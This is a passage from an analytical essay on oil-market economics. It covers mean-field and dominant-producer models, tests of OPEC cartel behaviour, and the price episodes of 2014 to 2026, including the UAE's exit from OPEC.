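The story fits the order of events, but the timing is harder to match. They say storage filled within a few weeks. They assume storage capacity of 5% of annual demand, and a surplus of 15% of demand would take four months to fill that much if it started empty, or about three if the cartel added another 4 percentage points. Either much of the storage was already full or the capacity open to traders was smaller than they assume.

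Storage levels could also be used to test this explanation. If the cartel floods the market by choice, the flood should begin when traders' tanks are nearly empty. Achdou and colleagues don't check whether the tanks were nearly empty in 2014. They note that nobody observes traders' storage directly, because the available figures also include strategic reserves and the stocks that refineries need to operate.

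A simpler explanation does not require storage. In Behar and Ritz (2017), OPEC either accommodates a price-taking fringe at a high price or fights for market share. They examine which market conditions made OPEC switch from the first strategy to the second after years of rising capacity outside OPEC. Having two distinct strategies can be enough to produce a sudden switch, as when Wiszniewska-Matyszkiel and Wrona's cartel changes from sharing the market to deterrence. Storage adds a reason for the price to recover gradually and for the episode to repeat. However, two episodes five years apart, the second set off by a pandemic, are weak evidence for a regular cycle.

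Some claims for the model go further. A commentary from the Center on Global Energy Policy uses the group's work to call the 2020 price war a "masterstroke" instead of a blunder. Kayrros' *What the Edmond model says about Saudi Arabia’s play for market share* states that the model, which the group calls Edmond, predicted negative prices in 2020, and that the risk of another price "cliff" has been high since late 2024. Kayrros supported the research, and one of the researchers, Jean-Michel Lasry, co-founded the company. In the 2020 paper, negative prices occur when the fringe is very large, but Achdou and colleagues attribute them to the model's lack of limits on the cartel's output and say a fringe that large is mostly irrelevant to oil.

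The abstract of a preliminary version of *A class of short-term models for the oil industry addressing speculative storage* was more modest, saying that "we do not claim that this game actually exists in the real world". The published version, *A class of short-term models for the oil industry* (Achdou, Bertucci and colleagues, 2022, *Finance and Stochastics*), says that the patterns "help explain" the price swings of 2015 and 2020. That description is fair, since the match is qualitative and was found after the fact.

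### Who is playing?

The cartel acts strategically as the major player, but the small producers in the fringe do not, because they follow a fixed investment rule without trying to predict what the cartel will do next.

In the capacity market, small firms respond less to a change by the cartel if they expect it to be temporary. In the cycle, however, they invest heavily during scarcity, just before a crash that the traders can predict. Credit limits explain why a firm can't invest more than it earns, but not why it would spend everything it has on wells whose oil will soon be sold into a glut. If the small firms looked ahead, they would probably expand less during scarcity, and the cartel would have less reason to flood the market.

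The minor players are the traders. Achdou and colleagues say that their price equation resembles a master equation but describes an equilibrium determined by arbitrage rather than the value of a game. They say one could refine the model by letting the traders play a mean-field game.

The two descriptions are closer than this suggests. Consider a small trader who holds $x$ barrels, takes the price as given and buys at the rate $y$. While storage is partly full, the trader's value $V$ satisfies

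$$rV = \max_y\left\{y\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial x} - p\Big)\right\} - g(k)\,x + \frac{dk}{dt}\frac{\partial V}{\partial k} + \frac{dz}{dt}\frac{\partial V}{\partial z}.$$

A trader would buy without limit if a stored barrel were worth more than the price, and would sell everything if it were worth less. So $\partial V/\partial x = p$, and $V = p(k,z)\,x$ solves the equation exactly when $p$ satisfies the no-arbitrage condition. The price equation is therefore the master equation for the value of one stored barrel, which corresponds to $A$, the value of one more unit of capacity in the two-year game. The traders' mean field is the single number $k$. Each trader is indifferent about how much to hold, so the model determines only the total.

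In this sense the model is a major-minor game between a cartel and a crowd of traders, with the fringe as part of the environment. In the Markovian feedback equilibrium, the cartel takes the traders' price function as given and influences later prices through $k$ and $z$. None of the existence theorems described earlier covers this model, because storage has hard limits and the solution jumps. Achdou notes in the lecture slides *A short-term model for the oil industry addressing commercial storage* (2023) that mathematicians know little about such systems and still lack a suitable definition of a solution that isn't smooth. There is also no proof ruling out a second equilibrium that the program didn't find.

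### Prices without a cartel

An earlier model from some of the same researchers shows how much prices can move without a large player. *A Long-Term Mathematical Model for Mining Industries* (Achdou, Giraud and colleagues, 2016) describes many small mines that choose how much to extract and how much to spend on finding new ore. Carmona lists this group's work among models with major and minor players, but in the mining model every producer is small. *A Parcimonious Long Term Mean Field Model for Mining Industries* (Achdou, 2017) states the assumption: "A single unit has no impact on the equilibrium."

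The model drops Hotelling's fixed stock. Spending $a$ per unit of reserves makes reserves grow at the rate $C\sqrt a$, so ore is something the industry produces by searching. Let $R$ be total reserves, $X$ the randomly changing level of demand, $h$ the share of reserves that mines can extract in a year and $u$ the value of a unit of ore in the ground. Extracting a unit costs $c$ and uses up ore worth $u$, so no mine sells for less than $c+u$. The price is

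$$p = \max\left\{\tilde D^{-1}\Big(\frac{hR}{X}\Big),\ c + u\right\},$$

where $\tilde D$ is the demand function when $X=1$. When demand is strong, every mine runs at full capacity and the price rises as high as it must to ration the ore. When demand is weak, some capacity stands idle and the price stays at $c+u$.

Since mines differ only in size and everything scales with size, the distribution reduces to the single number $R$. A mine's best spending on exploration is $a = C^2u^2/4$, which makes reserves grow at the rate $C^2u/2$. With the values fitted to copper, $C = 1$ and $h = 0.29$, a mine extracting at full capacity keeps its reserves steady when the value of ore, $u$, is 0.58. If ore is worth more, exploration outpaces extraction.

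Achdou, Giraud and colleagues fitted seven parameters to 40 years of monthly copper prices. The distributions of observed and modelled prices both have a narrow peak at low prices, from periods of weak demand, and a broad hump at higher prices. They made the same comparison for zinc. They still compared the model with the prices used to fit it, but they had 480 observations instead of two episodes.

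The copper market can do without a cartel partly because its buyers respond more to price. In the fitted model, a 1% price rise reduces copper demand by 0.8%. In the oil storage model, the same rise reduces oil demand by about 0.03% at a price of $64, so a small change in one producer's output affects the price much more. Kayrros' *The Oil Games* reports that the mining model fits oil less well than zinc or nickel, and attributes this to the greater differences among oil producers.

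The group's long-term oil model combines the two approaches. From the mining model it takes the idea that investment renews reserves, and it adds a cartel facing a fringe with limited credit. Over decades the market moves between high prices, which earn the cartel money but cost it market share, and low prices, which do the reverse. Storage appears only in a very simplified form, and the fringe's output follows a rule of the form

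$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \lambda p - \mu - \delta z,$$

where $\delta$, about 10% a year, is the rate at which its output declines without new investment.

In their 2020 paper, Achdou and colleagues say that this model can match key features of oil prices, investment and output over three decades. They listed the paper on the model as in preparation, and Achdou's May 2023 slides still describe the work without citing a publication. The storage model's calibrated parameters, including the 42% target and the price at which the fringe stops growing, come from that paper, so readers of the storage papers have had no published calibration to check them against.

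## How well does the dominant-producer model fit OPEC?

In the oil models so far, the cartel has one objective and makes one decision. OPEC has had eleven member governments since the United Arab Emirates left, and it sets output targets with Russia and other non-members in a group called OPEC+. Economists have been testing for four decades whether OPEC's members act together.

### Looking for a cartel in the output figures

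James Griffin's article *OPEC Behavior* (1985) compared four explanations of how much each member pumped, using quarterly data from 1971 to 1983. As Youhanna (1994), in *A Note on Modelling Opec Behavior 1983–1989*, summarises them, members might form a cartel, compete, pump just enough to meet a revenue target, or respond to changes in who owned the oil. The cartel version relates a member's output $q_i$ to the price and to the output $q_{-i}$ of the other members:

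$$\ln q_i = a + \gamma\ln p + b\,\ln q_{-i}.$$

Fixed market shares would require $\gamma = 0$ and $b = 1$, while a looser cartel requires only that $b$ be positive. Griffin rejected fixed shares for ten of eleven members but could not reject the looser cartel for any of the eleven, and concluded that the looser cartel explained output best.

Competitors' outputs also rise and fall together when demand changes, an objection Smith makes to Griffin and several later studies in *Inscrutable OPEC?* (2003; published in *The Energy Journal* in 2005). Griffin also rejected competition for five of the eleven members because they pumped less when the price was higher. But drilling costs tend to climb during an oil boom, and Griffin had no cost data to separate the effect of costs from that of price. Other economists repeated the test on later years and could reject competition for only two members.

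Smith then calculates how likely a test based on prices and costs would be to detect a dominant firm. A firm that steers the fringe sets a margin, as a fraction of the price, of

$$\frac{p-c}{p} = \frac{s}{|\epsilon_d| + (1-s)\,\epsilon_f},$$

where $s$ is its market share, $\epsilon_d$ the price elasticity of demand and $\epsilon_f$ that of everyone else's supply. (An elasticity is the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price.) This is the dominant-firm condition from the one-period market in percentage form. With Smith's values of 0.5 and 0.3 for the two elasticities and a Saudi share of 12%, the margin is 16% of the price. The standard error of the available cost estimates is about half of marginal cost, or 42% of the price. Even if Saudi Arabia were a perfect dominant firm, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about one time in ten.

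For a profit-maximising cartel of all OPEC members, with their 2025 share of 35%, the same formula gives a margin of half the price, and the chance of detecting market power rises to about 65%. Failure to find market power is therefore weak evidence against Saudi dominance and somewhat better evidence against such a cartel.

### Do members offset one another's changes?

Smith's own test needs no cost data. It counts how often one producer's output rises when the others' falls, or the reverse. Among price-takers, such offsetting changes should occur about half the time, by chance. They should be more frequent in a cartel that could shift production among its members at no cost, since it would keep moving output to whoever could produce most cheaply. Under the standard models of rivalry, the frequency should fall between these two.

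In Smith's monthly output data from January 1973 to December 2001, producers outside OPEC offset one another in 45.8% of months, close to chance. OPEC members offset the rest of OPEC in 33.0% of months, less often than any of the standard models predicts.

To explain this, Smith proposes that OPEC is a "bureaucratic cartel". Members have to negotiate every change, and it is easier to agree that everyone should cut than that one should cut while another expands. They therefore change their targets rarely and mostly in the same direction. After OPEC introduced formal quotas in April 1982, the monthly figure for Indonesia, for example, fell from 35.5% to 27.0%, while the average outside OPEC barely moved. Members also offset changes by outsiders more often than changes by one another, as one would expect of a group that coordinates internally.

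Something coordinated these countries' output, which most earlier tests could not show. But the bureaucratic cartel hypothesis is hard to reject, because it is consistent with almost any frequency, depending on how costly negotiation is. A shock that hit several Gulf producers at once would also make their outputs move together, and comparing them with producers elsewhere would not remove its effect. Iraq's departure from the quota system in July 1998 may offer a natural experiment. Its quarterly figure rose from 30.8% to 50%, but this is based on only 14 quarters, so chance could account for much of the rise.

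The test is inconclusive about whether Saudi Arabia acted as a dominant firm within OPEC. If it did, it didn't do so consistently enough to leave a clear pattern.

Two of the studies Smith reviews let behaviour change over time. Geroski, Ulph and Ulph (1987) gave each member an objective that combined its own profit with a variable weight on the others' profits. They rejected the hypothesis that behaviour was constant from 1966 to 1981 and found a pattern close to tit-for-tat, in which a producer cooperates as long as the others do and retaliates when they don't. Griffin and Neilson (1994) found the same pattern in Saudi output after the price collapse of 1985 and 1986. Markovian rules can capture this pattern only if the state includes a record of past behaviour.

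### Models that start from a dominant firm

Other economists assume the market structure and estimate its consequences. Golombek, Irarrazabal and Ma (2018), in *OPEC's market power*, fit a model of a dominant firm and a competitive fringe to quarterly data from 1986 to 2016. The parameters have the expected signs and are statistically significant, and the estimates imply that OPEC used market power. They also find that world GDP is the main driver of the oil price in the long run, so even a cartel that influences the price may explain only a small part of its movement.

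When a cartel holds back cheap oil, producers elsewhere extract costlier oil, as in the one-period market. In *(Mis)Allocation, Market Power, and Global Oil Extraction*, Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker (2019) use data on individual fields from 1970 to 2014 to compare actual extraction costs with the costs of extracting the cheapest oil first. The excess is about $744 billion, and they attribute 14.1% to 21.9% of it, or $105 to $163 billion, to market power.

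Market power has a measurable cost, but most of the misallocation has other causes. Wars, sanctions and governments that invest too little can also leave cheap oil in the ground. Attributing the whole $744 billion to OPEC would overstate the cartel's importance about fivefold or more.

In *A World Equilibrium Model of the Oil Market*, Bornstein, Krusell and Rebelo (2023) also use data on individual fields. They model the world economy with OPEC as a cartel and the other producers as a competitive fringe. They find that fracking lowers the long-run price of oil and makes it less volatile, because shale producers respond quickly to demand. The dominant-firm formula also suggests a lower price, since the cartel should charge a smaller margin when its rivals can expand more readily. But neither this model nor Golombek and colleagues' provides much evidence on whether OPEC acts as a cartel, because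 both assume that it does.

### Saudi Arabia's idle wells

The simplest and best evidence for a dominant producer is Saudi Arabia's idle capacity. The EIA estimates that in 2025 the country pumped 9.3 million barrels a day and had an effective capacity of 11.6 million. It left about a fifth of that capacity idle even though its oil is among the cheapest in the world to extract. A price-taker would do that only if it expected the oil to be worth much more later.

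Most other members have little spare capacity. JPT's *UAE to exit OPEC after 60 years citing new market reality* quotes an analyst at the consultancy Rystad who singles out Saudi Arabia and the UAE as the members with enough spare capacity to influence the market. This supports a model with Saudi Arabia as the dominant producer, perhaps joined by a few Gulf partners, more than one that treats all of OPEC as a cartel.

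We can't tell from a high price whether the dominant producer is Saudi Arabia alone or a cartel of all OPEC. Saudi Arabia produced roughly 12% of the world's crude in 2025. With Smith's elasticities, that share implies a margin of about 15% of the price. At a price of $70, that leaves about $59 to cover its costs. If extraction costs $10, as in the storage model, a Saudi barrel must be worth $49 in the ground for the model to fit. For a cartel of all OPEC, the margin is half the price, so the barrel need only be worth $25. Nobody observes the value of oil in the ground, so a modeller can usually choose a value that makes either case fit.

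Colgan (2012) disputes OPEC's market power, calling it a "useful fiction", but allows that a member may have some power of its own. Cheating on quotas is endemic, and after accounting for other influences on output, OPEC's members don't produce significantly less than comparable countries outside it. The published version, *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, keeps the same explanation for why the belief in OPEC's power survives. Membership is associated with receiving more ambassadors from other countries, so members have no reason to correct the belief. Bakr (2026), in *Leaving OPEC won’t give Venezuela its oil back*, similarly argues that Venezuela would lose political leverage by leaving, without adding much to its output.

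Colgan's evidence is strong against the claim that OPEC controls all its members, but weaker against the claim that Saudi Arabia is a dominant producer, since Saudi Arabia could move the price even if every other member ignored its quota. *OPEC – What Difference has it Made?*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, concludes that OPEC's pricing power comes and goes with market conditions and that no single model fits its behaviour. Four recent episodes show how much the dominant-producer model's fit depends on the period.

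### 2014 to 2016: declining to cut

Brent crude, the international benchmark, fell from about $112 a barrel in June 2014 to below $80 in November. On 27 November OPEC kept its production target at 30 million barrels a day. Saudi output then rose from about 9.7 million barrels a day in 2014 to about 10.4 million in 2016, and the price briefly fell below $30 in January 2016.

Shale wells take months to drill rather than years. To test whether a dominant producer would do this, we can model shale by making the fringe in the one-period market twice as responsive, so that it supplies $2(p-20)$ instead of $p-20$.

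| | Cartel output before | Cartel output after | Price before | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel steers the fringe | 50 | 55 | 35 | 28.3 |
| Cartel freezes the fringe | 33.3 | 27.5 | 43.3 | 37.5 |

A cartel that steers the fringe's output raises its own, while a cartel that takes the fringe's output as given cuts production. The Saudi response therefore fits the first case. It also fits competition, since price-takers don't cut production to support the price either. Chan and Sircar explain the same decision using small producers for whom oil saved for later has lost value.

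Competition is a weaker explanation for what followed. On 30 November 2016 OPEC agreed to cut about 1.2 million barrels a day, and on 10 December Russia and other producers agreed to cuts of their own. American output had fallen only from about 9.6 million barrels a day in April 2015 to about 8.6 million in the summer of 2016, so low prices had not driven shale out. But the group making cuts had grown. OPEC+ produced about 53% of the world's crude when it formed, according to EIA figures in The National (2026), and a larger group keeps more of the benefit of cutting its output.

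### March and April 2020: a fight between partners

When the pandemic cut demand, OPEC proposed to cut output by another 1.5 million barrels a day. Russia refused on 6 March 2020. Saudi Arabia then lowered its prices and announced that it would supply 12.3 million barrels a day in April, up from an output of less than 10 million. The price of Brent crude fell by about a quarter on 9 March. On 12 April OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels a day from May, about a tenth of world consumption before the pandemic. Eight days later the main American oil futures contract closed at minus $37.63 a barrel.

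If demand falls by 10 units at every price in a one-period market, a cartel acting as a single dominant firm cuts its output from 50 to 45. But if the cartel also splits into two equal halves that choose their output separately, together they produce 60, more than before demand fell, and the price drops from 35 to 25. If the halves reunite, output falls from 60 to 45 and the price recovers to 32.5. In 2020, output likewise rose and was then cut deeply.

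The storage cycle produces the same increase in output with a united cartel, which floods the market because the fringe has grown too large relative to demand. The split between Saudi Arabia and Russia explains the timing more directly, since the Saudi announcement came within days of Russia's refusal. Russia isn't a member of OPEC, so the split doesn't show that OPEC itself was divided. The April agreement is also an inexact measure of the group's restraint, because storage was filling up and many producers would have had to stop pumping anyway. Some American companies shut wells without any agreement.

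### 2025: more oil into a surplus

Eight OPEC+ countries reversed 2.2 million barrels a day of earlier cuts in 2025 and in October began to reverse another 1.65 million, according to Argus Media. They were due to have restored 411,000 barrels a day of that 1.65 million by the end of December. They did this even though the International Energy Agency expected supply to exceed demand by 2.4 million barrels a day in 2025 and by 4.1 million in 2026. OPEC itself forecast a more balanced market. The monthly average price of Brent fell from about $79 in January to about $64 in November.

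Middle East Online's *OPEC+ agrees to keep oil output unchanged* describes the increases as a push to regain market share, which is how a steering cartel would respond to a fringe that had grown more responsive. Many analysts instead saw them as punishment for Iraq and Kazakhstan, which had pumped above their targets. The output figures fit both accounts. Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025) reports that on 30 November 2025 the eight countries confirmed a pause in the increases for the first quarter of 2026, with targets of 10.103 million barrels a day for Saudi Arabia and 9.574 million for Russia.

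### 2026: targets without oil

After the war began on 28 February 2026, most members could no longer choose how much to produce. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut crude production by 8.89 million barrels a day in March and 11.25 million in May, about 14% of the world's 2025 output, according to EIA estimates in the Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31% without UAE* (2026). S&P Global's *UAE, OPEC's third largest producer, charts new course outside bloc* (2026) reports that Dated Brent, the price of physical cargoes, rose above $144 in early April.

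Meanwhile, OPEC+ countries raised their targets every month from April to September. Xinhua's *OPEC+ to maintain oil output for 3rd consecutive month in December* (2026) gives the December targets as 10.48 million barrels a day for Saudi Arabia, 9.95 million for Russia and 4.43 million for Iraq, and 31.01 million for the seven countries that set them. But the war kept most Gulf members well below their targets in November. Argus Media's *UAE calls time on Opec to chart its own path* says the question had become how much oil producers could physically deliver, not how much they were willing to supply. A model in which producers choose their output doesn't apply to such a market, so the price spike of 2026 isn't evidence for or against OPEC's market power.

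The UAE's departure from OPEC bears on how well the model fits. The UAE produced 3.4 million barrels a day in 2025 and had a capacity of 4.2 million. Pumping the other 0.8 million would add 1% to world output and, with Smith's elasticities, lower the price by a little over 1%. The UAE's revenue would rise by about a fifth if nobody retaliated. A medium-sized member of the cartel therefore has much the same incentive to raise output as a small producer outside it.

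Members may also disagree about what a saved barrel is worth. Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026) quotes Rystad's view that producers with spare capacity may prefer to sell their reserves and protect their market share as oil demand approaches a peak. A member that expects low prices in twenty years should pump now, even if another member expects higher prices and wants to wait. The models assign a single value $v_0$ to the cartel's oil, so they can't represent this disagreement. US pressure also encourages higher output. Axios cites analysts who call the UAE's exit a win for the White House, which had urged Gulf producers to leave OPEC and pump more.

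Without the UAE, the OPEC+ share of world crude in 2025 would have been about 42% instead of 46%. OPEC's remaining members are Algeria, Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Gabon, Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. Iran had attacked the UAE with missiles and drones in the weeks before the UAE left (New Energy World, 2026).

In an official statement earlier in 2026, OPEC+ fixed its overall production level only until 31 December (Al Riyadh Daily, *41st OPEC and non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting*). *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the group had planned to base its 2027 targets on a first review of every member's capacity, but postponed that plan at its meeting on 29 November 2026. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq considers that too low and has warned that it may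 leave if its quota doesn't rise. Kazakhstan also disputes its figure.

Delegates said the current targets would stay in place for the first quarter of 2027, and the group will set later ones in June 2027 or sooner. The official statement listed no quotas for 2027 and, as Johnston (2026) points out in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, didn't explicitly extend the old ones. Brent had closed at $90.84 two days before the meeting, according to the Associated Press's *Major OPEC+ members end meeting without disclosing 2027 production targets* (2026). Smith's bureaucratic cartel describes this meeting well, since a single firm would have no reason to bargain with itself over its capacity.

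### Several large players

If OPEC isn't one player, the simplest alternative is to model it as several. Wood Mackenzie's *UAE's exit rattles OPEC's grip on the oil market* suggests that the UAE and OPEC may now compete for market share, which could push prices sharply lower. We can see the effect of a split in the one-period market by replacing the cartel with two equal producers.

| | Output of the large players | Price | Their total profit |
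|---|---|---|---|
| One cartel, freezing the fringe | 33.3 | 43.3 | 1,111 |
| Two rivals, freezing the fringe | 50 | 35 | 1,250 |
| One cartel, steering the fringe | 50 | 35 | 1,250 |
| Two rivals, steering the fringe | 66.7 | 26.7 | 1,111 |

Two rivals that take the fringe's output as given can together produce exactly as much as one steering cartel. With linear curves, the outputs match whenever the number of equal rivals is $1 + S'/|D'|$, where $S'$ and $D'$ are again the slopes of fringe supply and demand. Economists can't then tell the two cases apart from total output and the price, which is another reason they have found OPEC's structure hard to infer. Changes in output over time may help distinguish them. In the 2014 example, doubling the fringe's response makes the steering cartel expand to 55, while the two rivals cut their joint output to 44.

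Partial cooperation fits in too. Following Geroski, Ulph and Ulph, let each of the two rivals put a weight $\theta$ on the other's profit. If both freeze the fringe, their joint output is

$$q = \frac{100}{2+\theta}.$$

Output falls from 50 with no cooperation ($\theta = 0$) to 33.3 with full cooperation. If $\theta$ drops from 0.5 to zero, output rises from 40 to 50 with no change in demand or costs.

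In a mean-field game, each large player gets its own value function. With two, these are $V^1(t,x_1,x_2,\mu)$ and $V^2(t,x_1,x_2,\mu)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their states, and the pair of master equations becomes a set of three. Compared with the single cartel's equation, the one for $V^1$ gains the terms

$$a^{2*}\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial x_2} + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 V^1}{\partial x_2^2},$$

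which describe the second player's chosen movement and its noise. The small firms now respond to both players' histories. The number of small firms still drops out of the problem, but the contest between the large players remains an ordinary game between a few participants, with whatever multiple equilibria that game has.

In *Multi-population Mean Field Games with Multiple Major Players*, Dayanikli and Laurière (2023) model regulators of carbon emissions as the large players and groups of electricity producers as the populations of small players. They prove that the small players have exactly one equilibrium given the regulators' policies, then find the Nash equilibrium among the regulators. An oil version could make Saudi Arabia, Russia and the UAE the large players and divide the small producers into shale and conventional populations.

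### A group that cooperates

The other replacement treats the cartel as a group that maximises its members' joint profit while everyone else competes. Its members then need a reason to stay. Suppose the steering cartel in the one-period market has five equal members, each with a quota of 10 and a capacity of 12.5. If one member leaves, it pumps at full capacity, and the remaining members choose the output that maximises their joint profit.

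| Members outside | Price | Profit of each remaining member | Profit of each member outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 250 | none outside |
| 1 | 31.9 | 239 | 273 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 234 | 234 |

The first member to leave gains 9%. A second would earn 234 outside the group and 239 inside, so it stays. One exit therefore need not make the group collapse, even though the member that left earns more than those that stayed. The members in this example have the same quota-to-capacity ratio as the UAE had, about 80%, but the result depends on the remaining four adjusting to the exit rather than starting a price war.

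When the group has very many members, its problem becomes one of mean-field control, in which the group chooses a single rule for all members to maximise their average payoff. Each member takes into account its effect on the group's distribution, just as Carmona and Zhu's major player takes into account its effect on the fringe. Bensoussan, Huang and Laurière (2018), in *Mean Field Control and Mean Field Game Models with Several Populations*, study two large populations that may cooperate internally while competing with each other. They find that competition between two such coalitions requires a system of master equations, because each coalition must allow for how the other will respond as the distributions change.

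*From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa* (Carmona, Dayanikli, Delarue and colleagues, 2023) examines how cooperation breaks down. In one of its games, each player's cost is a weighted mixture of the competitive and cooperative costs, a continuum version of the weight $\theta$. In another, a given share of the players abandon the cooperative plan and pursue their own interests, which fairly describes quota cheating.

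A continuum of cooperating members is a poor model of OPEC, because Saudi Arabia alone produced a third of the group's oil in 2025. A model with a few large players facing a continuum of small firms would fit better. Each large player would put some weight on the others' profits. That weight would have to be a state variable that falls when a member cheats and recovers slowly, and the small firms would need to forecast it before drilling.
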